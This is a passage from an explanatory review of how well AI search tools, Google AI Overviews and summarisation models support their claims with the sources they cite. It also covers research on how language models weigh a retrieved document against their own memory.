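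Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, replied that its own testing found AI-Assisted Research about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions its customers ask. LexisNexis said that its promise of "hallucination-free" results meant that linked citations lead to real documents, not that answers are perfect. Both replies are compatible with the study's figures. Some of the Stanford questions had false premises or concerned recently changed law, which makes them harder than routine research, and an answer can link to a real case but describe it wrongly.

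### What public search assistants got wrong

Public AI search products have made claims their cited sources don't support since they first appeared. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The models behind those products are no longer in use, so the figures are mainly useful as a baseline.

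Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in medical answers. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* introduced SourceCheckup, which splits an answer into statements and uses a language model to compare each with the page it cites. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Across all the models, including some that had no web access and had to recall their links, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported.

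In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool to name the article, its publisher, its date and its web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. The tools still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The tools often named a wrong source instead of reporting that they hadn't found the right one. ChatGPT, for example, misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times. Few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, so these rates are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary questions.

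In the broadest test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 31% of answers had serious ones, such as missing or misleading attributions. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20% of all answers. The 45% figure is higher because it also includes answers with other faults, such as poor sourcing, missing context or opinion presented as fact.

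The BBC had run a similar test on its own some months earlier, and the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. The questions changed between rounds, which may explain some of the drop, but a 14-point fall is large enough that the assistants had probably improved. Perplexity claims on its website that its research mode is 93.9% accurate. That figure comes from SimpleQA, where each question has one short answer and answers aren't marked down for missing context.

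### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews reach more people than any of these assistants. Google says they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model draws on retrieved pages. Two audits in 2026 tested how well those pages support the overviews and got very different results.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered searches that were trending in the United States into Google over 40 days. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 returned an overview. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each with the cited pages. They found support for 89.0% of the claims. Of the overviews they could check, 41.9% had support for every claim.

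The unsupported 11.0% of claims fall into three groups. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page that the researchers could read mentioned the information. One such claim was that a particular website sold tickets for the Coachella festival. For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. For the other 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other, for example about the year a film came out. Xu and colleagues combine the last two groups when they report that 4.1% of claims conflict with their sources.

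In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions to Google from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI built from realistic health conversations. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the checkable statements in these overviews. In one case, the overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages recommended this.

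| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | trending searches, half of them about sport | health questions, typically about 31 words long |
| Dates | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Unit | one atomic claim | one paragraph or bullet point |
| Evidence | all readable pages cited anywhere in the overview | only the pages cited for that statement |
| If a cited page is unreadable | the claim can still fail | a statement that would fail is left out |
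| Verifier | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, corrected for its errors |
| Supported | 89.0% | 56.7% |

### Why one audit found 89% and the other 57%

The effect of the verifier is the easiest to estimate. HallOumi, an open model that classifies claims as supported or not, accepted 47.1% of the statements. Agnoli and colleagues had people label 100 statements. HallOumi accepted 76.1% of those that people considered supported and rejected 90.9% of the rest, so it was too strict. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction for these errors gives an estimated share of supported statements of (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. With only 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%. Even the top of that range is 20 percentage points below the other audit's figure.

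It is harder to judge whether Grok was too strict. Annotators agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts, and the other two were too lenient. But the annotators looked at the references Grok had matched to each claim, which made it harder for them to notice support that Grok had missed on another page.

The topic doesn't explain the gap. Agnoli and colleagues call the other audit's queries non-medical, but those queries included 278 health searches, 74 of which returned an overview. Health had the highest support rate of any category, at 94.8%. Question length also matters little. HallOumi's uncorrected rate rose only from 47.1% to 49.9% for single questions of at most 44 words, and it was 52.2% for questions with the simplest grading criteria.

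The kind of health question may matter more. Google says it shows overviews where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It showed them for 27% of the trending health searches, so that sample contains only the searches Google chose to answer. HealthBench questions nearly always got an overview, including complicated ones asking for advice on a particular person's situation. A web page is less likely to give that advice explicitly than to state a fact from the week's news.

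The choice of evidence may well be the biggest remaining cause. An overview in the first audit cites eight pages on average. If the third page supports a sentence but Google has attached the fifth page to it, Xu and colleagues count the sentence as supported, while Agnoli and colleagues count it as unsupported. The first rule measures whether the information appears anywhere in the cited pages. The second measures whether a reader who opens the link beside a statement will find it there, which is closer to citation support as defined earlier.

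The first rule also does not distinguish between cited and uncited sentences. In the health audit, 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation, and the 56.7% figure excludes them. Counting them as failures, as ALCE does, would lower the rate to about 40%.

Other differences make the gap look smaller than it is. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, so they counted a claim that rests on a video as unsupported. If every failed claim in an overview that cites such a page were in fact supported, the unsupported rate would drop from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather pages also caused false failures because their numbers had changed by the time the researchers downloaded them. In the health audit, unreadable pages raise the score instead. A statement counts as supported if a readable page supports it, but it is excluded if no readable page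 does and an unreadable one might have. If all 2,618 statements excluded for this reason had failed, the uncorrected rate would be 39% rather than 47%. The health audit also passes a whole paragraph when half of its factual sentences have support.

Nobody has applied both methods to the same overviews, so the number of points due to each difference is unknown. The overviews were also five months apart, and Google may have changed the system in between. Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi, ran a separate evaluation that *The New York Times* reported in April 2026. Agnoli and colleagues note that it found 67% support, which is between the two audits' figures.

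The two figures measure different kinds of support, and neither measures how many statements are false. Most of what an overview says about a trending topic appears somewhere in its sources. In answers to detailed health questions, the specific link beside a statement fails to support it about two times in five.

Researchers also confuse units when citing each other. Xu and colleagues describe SourceCheckup's range of 50% to 90% as a share of statements, but it is a share of whole answers. This error makes the earlier systems look far worse than they were when compared with the 11.0%.

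### Are the sources better or worse than ordinary results?

The audits also seem to disagree about the quality of the cited pages. Xu and colleagues rated websites on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, while those on the first page of results for the same searches averaged 0.611. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited slightly worse pages than ordinary search returned. They checked whether each page met six criteria, such as naming a qualified author, giving a date and disclosing funding. The ordinary results did better on four criteria and about the same on the other two.

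Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. The first audit compares overviews with the entire first page, where 41% of links lead to user-generated content such as social media posts and videos, compared with 14% in overviews. The health audit uses only the top five results and leaves out videos. When Xu and colleagues also compared overviews with the top five, the sites cited in overviews were slightly less credible. The audits are therefore compatible. Overviews tend to cite better sites than the first page as a whole, but not better sites than its top results.

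They also measure different things. A site's reputation is the same for all its pages, while a date or a named author belongs to one page. A personal health blog can meet several of the six criteria and still give bad advice. The differences in the health audit are also small. Cleveland Clinic made up 8.0% of the ordinary results and 4.7% of the pages cited in overviews, while WebMD made up 1.4% and 2.0%. Sites of the US National Institutes of Health made up about 12% of both.

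The advantage of overviews in the first audit also depends on the rating used. A rating based on how news sites link to each other showed no significant difference between overviews and the first page.

In both audits, Google chose the pages for overviews differently from its ordinary results. Google describes overviews as backed by "top web results", but 29.8% of the cited sites in the first audit did not appear on the first page of results. In the health audit, overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the cited sites from beyond the first page scored slightly higher for credibility than the others.

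### Good sources, supported claims and correct answers

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources cited in Google's overviews was largely independent of whether those sources supported the overviews' claims. A model can misstate a Reuters article as easily as a blog post. Citing more reputable sites would therefore do little by itself to reduce unsupported claims, and readers can infer almost nothing about an overview's faithfulness from a familiar name among its links.

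Agnoli and colleagues also found almost no relationship between support and medical quality. Doctors wrote criteria for each HealthBench question that add points for useful content and subtract them for wrong or dangerous content. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these criteria. In a check on other graded answers, it agreed with doctors slightly more closely than the doctors agreed with each other. Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The rank correlation between how many of an overview's statements had support and its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship. The 320 overviews that cited nothing scored about the same as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2%).

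This result doesn't show that an unsupported medical statement is as likely to be true as a supported one. The support rate covers only the statements an overview makes, whereas the medical score depends mostly on what the overview leaves out. Even for accuracy, 89% of the lost points came from missing content and only 11% from stated errors. A short overview could therefore have perfect support and a poor score. Errors by HallOumi and GPT-4.1 would also hide a modest relationship between the two measures. Among shorter questions, the correlation was 0.06, statistically significant but tiny. Doctors would need to grade the statements one by one to test whether supported ones are more likely to be true.

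The finding means that neither measure can substitute for the other. A company could cite a supporting page for every sentence without making its health advice more complete, or improve the advice without making the citations more reliable. A single grade for correctness is not enough either. On HealthBench's general check, 93.4% of overviews contained no factual errors, but among the 2,065 overviews for which the doctors' criteria named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made at least one such claim. Overviews did better on the 413 emergency questions, recommending care with the right urgency in 94.9% of them.

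Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible reasons why better-supported answers were not better medically. The retrieved pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus. Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may be answering mostly from parametric memory. Or the system may add citations after writing the answer. The audit has no answers from Gemini to the same questions without search, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

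## When a document contradicts the model's memory, which wins?

Researchers test whether a model answers from retrieved pages or from parametric memory by making the two disagree, because when they agree the answer looks the same either way. Current chat models usually repeat the claim in a contradicting passage when the prompt contains only that passage and the question. They do so less often if they have already given their own answer, particularly about well-known facts. Some almost never do so when the prompt tells them to rely on their own knowledge.

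### Three kinds of conflict

Researchers usually divide knowledge conflicts into three kinds, following a 2024 survey by Rongwu Xu and colleagues. In a context-memory conflict, a retrieved passage contradicts what the model recalls. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the men's football World Cup as an example. A model trained before the 2026 final may recall Argentina as the champions, while a newer page reports that Spain beat them. In a conflict between passages, two retrieved pages disagree, like the old guidebook and the recent page on the world's tallest structure. In a conflict within memory, the model has learned incompatible claims, and its answer may change with the wording of the question.

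Two passages can disagree without either being wrong. *Who's Who* (2024) collects Wikipedia passages about people or things that share a name, so two of them may give different birth dates because they describe different people. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) uses the top ten Google results for each query. Its annotators had to read the pages to label the type of conflict, for example to separate conflicting opinions from complementary information, because the query alone wasn't enough. A question about a changing fact, for instance, doesn't always return pages that disagree. Real contradictions also occur, and *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) points to two collections of Wikipedia passages that support incompatible answers.

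### The standard experiment

Most of the research concerns context-memory conflict. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual experiment. The researcher asks the model a question without a document and records the reply, such as "Warsaw" for the capital of Poland. The researcher then gives the model a passage that contradicts this reply, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and asks the question again. The new reply is classified as memory (Warsaw), context (London) or other.

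These labels don't show which answer is correct. Bae and colleagues also ran the experiment on programming tasks, where following the document is usually right. They had Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters write a program, then told them that a function in it was deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using it. The models mostly kept using the old function. When the prompt also named a replacement, the largest model often wrote both functions, which counts as "other".

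A reply that follows the passage doesn't always show that the model prefers the passage to its memory, because the model may have no remembered answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the smaller models in their study could not name the author of any book in the test when they had no document.

### Results that seem to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and their models still gave the remembered answer about 47% of the time. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models gave that answer about 96% of the time. Both figures are as reported in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which calls the difference a 49-point gap. Subtracting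 them is a mistake, because the 47% counts answers from memory and the 96% counts answers from the passage.

*ClashEval* (2024) also considers whether the document or the model's memory is correct. The table shows, in percent, how five models of that time behaved when only one of the two answers was right. The remaining replies in each case gave the other answer or neither.

| Model | Kept a correct memory against a wrong passage | Followed the wrong passage | Followed a correct passage against a wrong memory |
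|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 |

All five models followed correct passages more often than wrong ones, so they weren't simply copying. In *ClashEval*, models kept their own answer more often when they had been confident in it and when the passage's answer was implausible. Confidence and implausibility don't establish which answer is true, but they help as long as models tend to be more confident when they are right and false passages tend to look implausible.

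### Do "three regimes" explain the differences?

Jeripity Venkata argues that the earlier studies measured three different situations, or regimes. In the first, the model sees only a passage and a question, and the quality of the passage determines the outcome. In the second, the model's own answer is also an option, and the outcome depends on how well the model has learned the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to use.

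He tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions with a popularity figure for each subject. Each passage was one sentence with a false answer of the right type, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The director was Gus Trikonis.) For the second regime, the model answered the question first and saw the false sentence in the next turn of the conversation. For the third, he ran a smaller test of 100 questions in which he told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the false answer. "Obscure" questions are the third whose subjects have the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" questions are the third whose subjects have the most.

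| Model | Passage only: obscure | Passage only: famous | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

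When told to use only the document, every model gave the false answer essentially every time. After giving a first answer, every model except Gemini was clearly less likely to follow the false sentence when the subject was more popular. For each roughly 2.7-fold increase in a subject's page views, the odds of following the false sentence fell by 31–40%.

The experiment supports less of the theory than these figures suggest. According to the theory, Longpre and Xie got different results because a swapped name leaves other details in the passage that don't fit, while a fluent passage has no such clues. The experiment used single sentences, which have no other details, so it didn't test this explanation. The models also changed a great deal between the two studies, which could explain the difference just as well. Another contradiction the theory is meant to resolve, between a paper attributed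 to Augenstein and colleagues and one by Xie and colleagues, may not exist. The reference for the first has the identifier of the second, so both findings probably come from the same paper.

The first two regimes also differ in wording, although Jeripity Venkata writes that only the structure of the conversation changed. The second turn began "New source disagrees," which warns the model about a conflict and may account for some of the drop. His results give GPT-5.5's rate after its own answer as 71.0% for famous facts and 94.6% for obscure ones, but his discussion of safety gives 94.6% as the rate for famous facts.

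The instruction to ignore the document had the largest effect, but DeepSeek and Llama often used the document anyway. Telling a model in the prompt to distrust its documents is therefore weak protection with some models.

### What else changes the result

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on capital cities. The basic prompt was "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, though much of this was because they had memorized more facts.

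These prompts contain one statement and no earlier answer, so they belong to the first regime, where how well the model knows a fact should matter little. Yet 17 of the 31 models answered from memory clearly more often when the country's name was common in text. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern in Jeripity Venkata's test. Qwen3-32B, the largest model Fouilhé and colleagues tested, did not. Qwen3's training data may be so large that the model learned even rarely mentioned countries well, or general word frequency may be a poor guide to what that data contained.

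The wording of the question mattered most. Given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital with the basic prompt, but gave it 95% of the time when the question became an unfinished sentence, "Of course, the capital of Poland is". "Of course" usually introduces common knowledge, which may make the well-known answer a likelier continuation. Testing a single prompt therefore can't establish whether a model generally favors its memory or the statement it is given.

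Replacing the false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the context more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. This fits the findings of Xie and colleagues, but coherence may be only part of the reason. A passage that elaborates on a claim tends to repeat it, and stating the falsehood twice was enough to raise the rate of following the context to 85–97% in the Pythia models. Part of the effect may also be contextual entrainment, a general tendency to reuse words from the prompt. An unrelated paragraph about plant cells, placed between the statement and the question, raised the rate from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model but lowered it by up to 39 points in other families.

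The researchers used raw text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, and read only the first ten tokens of each reply. Their results show how unstable the balance between document and memory is, but they don't estimate how a chatbot would behave. Invented contradictions also poorly represent what search returns. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a lecture on her group's research, Augenstein (2025) reports that conflicts are rare in retrieved evidence and that models resist real documents less than synthetic tests suggest.

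Her group also found that passages changed the model's answers least often for facts that change regularly, and more often for facts that never do. A search system needs the opposite. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he used the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a measure of change. But his questions were mostly about films and books, whose directors and authors don't change, so his result doesn't contradict hers.

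### Memory heads and context heads

A language model is a stack of layers that update a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then copies information from the highest-scoring tokens into the current token's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

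Activation patching tests whether a particular part of the model affects the answer. The researcher runs one prompt and saves the activations of, say, one attention head, then runs a second prompt and replaces that head's activations with the saved ones. The later layers then run as normal. If the answer switches from "Warsaw" to "London", that head had a causal effect. A cruder test, called ablation, sets the head's output to zero.

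Jin, Cao and colleagues claimed in 2024 that models have separate memory heads, which contribute remembered facts, and context heads, which contribute information from the prompt. Switching off selected heads changed how models responded when the prompt contradicted their memory. If the two kinds of head were fully separate, disabling a few memory heads would be enough to make a model follow its documents.

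Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that some attention heads contribute to both the memory answer and the context answer at once. The paper also introduced a test set called ParaConflict. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' summary of the work, heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so a head that promotes memory on one set of prompts may promote context on another. They also report that the effects of several interventions don't simply add up. Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, runs the model twice. It saves the outputs of the most useful heads in the first run and adds a scaled copy of them in the second.

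Research on retrieval heads, which copy words from the prompt into the answer, supports the same conclusion. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, hid a sentence in a long text and asked models to find it. They counted a head as retrieving at a step if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and was also the token the model wrote next. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 13 heads did this at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did it at least once. Disabling the heads active at each step did far more damage than disabling the same number of heads that retrieve most often on average, so a fixed list of retrieval heads misses much of the copying.

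*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a few attention heads can strongly affect whether a model finds the right answer. The researchers gave a small Llama model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Increasing the attention from 20 of its 672 heads to that document raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, but the system had to be told which document it was. A version without that information reached 67.1%. The other documents were distracting but didn't contradict the answer, so the experiment didn't test how a model chooses between conflicting answers.

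The competition between the two answers becomes visible mostly in the later layers. Researchers see this with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-token scores as if that layer were the last. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, saw something similar for conflicts within memory. They trained one copy of a model on contradictory biographies of invented people and another on consistent ones. Both copies grew more certain of the next word through the middle layers, but the copy trained on contradictory biographies became less certain again in the final few layers.

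Pham and colleagues found no single circuit for handling conflicts between a document and the model's memory. Patching one layer with activations from the consistent copy flipped a small Llama model's answer in 62% of the invented cases, but in only 43% of the real ones. Attention heads specialised in one of the two competing facts were much rarer in the real cases, which helps explain the difference.

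### Does the model use the signal researchers can read?

Even when researchers can predict from a model's activations which source it will follow, and can push it towards the other, the model may not normally use that mechanism to choose. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tried to find out whether it does. They kept a false claim the same and changed only its stated authority. One prompt read, "The grass is definitely purple." In another, the claim was presented as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed 90% of the authoritative claims and 14% of the weak ones.

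The researchers averaged the model's activations on prompts that stated true claims in authoritative wording, then subtracted the average for weak wording to get an "authority direction". Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations on prompts with weakly worded false claims raised the rate at which the model followed those claims from 14% to 76%. This shows that the direction can control the answer, but an artificial change of that size may have effects that never occur in normal use.

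They therefore swapped naturally occurring values. For each pair of prompts, they measured how far the activations lay along the authority direction, exchanged those two values at eight layers, and left everything else unchanged. Their measure of the effect is:

gap closure = (rise in the weak prompts + fall in the authoritative prompts) / original gap

The result was 68% for Qwen, 56% for a Llama model and 30% for OLMo, and close to zero for random directions. The formula adds the effects of two swaps, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%, and the average swap closed between 15% and 34% of the gap. This is good evidence both that the models use the authority signal and that most of the effect of authority works through other mechanisms.

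The direction also transferred poorly to other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from materials. With facts about states and countries, the researchers could read a claim's authority from the activations almost perfectly using a direction from the other subject. But changing the activations along that direction at any one layer moved the model's choices by less than 4 percentage points, while changing the claim's authority moved them by 45 to 49. Changing the activations at several layers might have had a larger effect. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiments concern how a claim is worded rather than whether its source deserves trust.

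### Three ways to change the balance

Context-aware decoding leaves the model as it is and changes how the system picks each token. The system runs the model twice, once with the document c and the question x, and once with the question alone. It then scores each candidate token y as:

(1 + α) · logit(y|c,x) − α · logit(y|x)

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and setting it to zero leaves the model's scores unchanged. Suppose the document reports that Spain won in 2026 and the question asks who the world champions are. The logits in this example are invented.

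| | Argentina | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 5 | 2 |
| With the document | 4 | 3.5 |
| Adjusted, α = 0.5 | 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | 1.5 × 3.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.25 |

With the document and no correction, the model still gives Argentina the higher probability, 62% if these are the only two options. After the correction, Spain has 68%. The document had narrowed Argentina's logit lead from 3 to 0.5, and the formula extends that change in the same direction. Any α above 0.2 reverses the answer here. But the formula doesn't measure whether the document is correct. If the page had falsely named Norway and produced the same logits, the system would have answered "Norway". The method also needs two runs of the model and access to its logits, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

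Activation steering adds a direction to the model's activations, as in the first part of the purple grass experiment. Unlike context-aware decoding in its usual form, it can push the model towards its memory as easily as towards the document. But it requires access to the model's internals and a direction that suits the task. Bae and colleagues trained simple classifiers on factual questions to detect which source a model was using. On programming tasks, these classifiers mostly performed near chance, though one at a single layer of the largest model reached about 81%. The team's steering improved success by at most 12.6% over a random baseline.

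Training can teach a system when to prefer each source. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, gave Llama 3 three extra signals: how closely the passage matches the question in meaning, how well the two match factually, and whether the model could probably answer without the passage. They trained only a few added input vectors and small networks, not the model's own weights. Misleading passages overrode correct memories 29.3 percentage points less often than with ordinary prompting, and the system was 21.4 points better at using a passage to fill a gap in its knowledge. Some of the tests used conflicts that the researchers had built themselves. The factual signal also compares the passage with the question rather than with the remembered answer, so it is unclear how it detects that the passage and the remembered answer disagree.

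Ordinary training also changes how often a model answers from memory instead of the document, even when that isn't the training's purpose. Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect of the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Qwen3 gave the remembered answer less often afterward, by 12.7 points on average, while one version of Ministral gave it more often, by 20.9 points. Augenstein's group compared a wide range of techniques for making models use their context, from prompts to changes in the activations, and found that none was clearly best.

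### Should a model always follow the document?

Judging a method requires deciding what the system should do, and researchers disagree about that. Some think a system should always follow its documents. Someone who asks what a contract says wants the contract's terms, even if they are unusual. The rule also makes errors easier to trace, since a reader can compare the answer with the page. It fails when a document is out of date. If an old guidebook calls the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest structure, the model would have to repeat the claim even if it has learned that the Burj Khalifa is taller.

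The other view is that a model should weigh the document against its memory. This would catch the guidebook's error but could fail on the World Cup. A model that has read four years of articles about Argentina's title may be confident enough to reject a correct report of Spain's win, because confidence reflects how often a claim appeared in training, not whether it is still true. The finding that changeable facts are the hardest to update suggests this failure is common enough to matter.

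Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue in *Task Matters* that the answer depends on the task. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for remembered knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included a highly plausible contradiction. A model that always follows documents would do badly on such tasks but well on questions about what a contract says. This rule is enough when the user says which source to use, but most search queries don't specify one. Some systems show both answers with their sources, which helps readers who have the time and knowledge to choose between them.

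For ordinary questions, whether a model should always follow the document or weigh it against memory depends on how often the document is right when the two disagree. Suppose the document is right in a share w of conflicts and the model is right in the rest. Always following the document then gives a correct answer with probability w. By a rough calculation from the *ClashEval* figures, Claude Opus, which partly weighed the two, would be correct with probability 0.901w + 0.585(1 − w). That is higher than w whenever w is below about 86%. The threshold is 77% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-3.5, so the better a model judges which source is right, the wider the range in which weighing helps. In a well-kept collection of current company files, w may be above all three thresholds. Nobody has measured w on the open web, where it probably varies a great deal between a question about yesterday's news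 and one about a long-settled fact.

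## Why do summaries say things their source does not?

Summarising tests faithfulness more directly than answering a search query, because the model receives the right document and doesn't have to find it. Models still write things that the document doesn't support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) classifies these errors by where the information comes from. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent information in the document, while extrinsic hallucinations add information that a reader couldn't infer from it. Later papers, such as *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023), define intrinsic errors more simply as those that contradict the document and extrinsic errors as those that can't be verified from it.

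One BBC article in the 2020 study reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It named Boris Johnson as the current mayor and Labour's Sadiq Khan as Goldsmith's likely main rival. Summaries by three different models included these details:

| Detail in a summary | Relation to the article | True at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith "has been elected as the new mayor" | contradicts it | no |
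| Khan is a "former London mayor" | not in it, though the name and the office both are | no |
| The election is in 2016 | not in it | yes |

The two sets of definitions classify the Khan error differently. Maynez and colleagues call it intrinsic because the model built it from material in the article. The error is extrinsic under the later definition because the article doesn't say whether Khan had ever been mayor.

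The year is the hardest case because it is correct and appears in the journalist's own summary, but not in the article. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) suggests that true additions could improve a summary, and Maynez and colleagues accept them too. But a reader can't tell a true addition from a false one without checking another source, and over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations in the 2020 study were false.

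### The errors in RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a larger collection of such errors. Six models from 2023 answered questions from three passages each, summarised news, and described restaurants and bars from Yelp records. Two people independently marked the unsupported words in each of the 17,790 responses. They recorded whether each error conflicted with the source or added something to it, and whether it was evident or subtle.

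| Type | Source | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people travelled by road. | A team airlifted them. |
| Subtle conflict | The law bars "disparaging" trademarks. | The law bars "disqualified" trademarks. |
| Evident addition | A couple divorced in 1968. | They divorced but later reconciled. |
| Subtle addition | Stir in onions. | Stir in cooked onions. |

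The annotators found at least one error in 43.1% of responses, ranging from about 14% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 66% for Mistral 7B. Those models are long out of date, but the collection remains useful because people labelled the errors by hand. Additions were much more common than conflicts. Niu and colleagues counted true additions as errors, partly because a model's memory may be outdated, but labelled them separately. By their counts, about 29% of the errors in question answering may have been true, compared with 8% in news summaries.

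### Where the errors come from

One proposed cause is the summaries that models learn from. The BBC dataset treats each article's introductory sentence as its summary, and the rest of the article doesn't always repeat what that sentence says. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of these human-written summaries and in 73–79% of summaries by four models trained on them. A model trained this way can learn to include outside facts. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) cites a study of dialogue models in which unsupported content was even more common in the output than in the training data. Training summaries don't explain everything, since intrinsic errors, which misrepresent the source, appeared in 7.4% of the human-written summaries but in 17–20% of the models'.

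Another cause is parametric memory, the knowledge a model retains from training. A phrase like "London mayoral election" often follows a year, so a model may add one even if the article doesn't give it. The 2020 results fit this explanation. About 6.6% of the extrinsic hallucinations from a model pre-trained on general text were true, compared with 2.2% from a model without that training. But the pre-trained model also wrote the most faithful summaries of the four models, so background knowledge seems to help a model understand the document as well as leading it to add information.

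Prompts can also ask for more than the document contains. The Yelp task asked for 100 to 200 words about a business, using a few data fields and up to three customer reviews. Errors appeared in 68.6% of these descriptions, compared with about 30% of responses in the other tasks. One review praised a bar's "amazing happy hour", and a model added that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Models also treated empty fields as "no". This mistake accounted for 17.7% of all errors in the task and 59% of GPT-4's. The task differed from the others in data format as well as required length, so the comparison can't show how much of the higher error rate came from asking for too much.

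### Science summaries that claim too much

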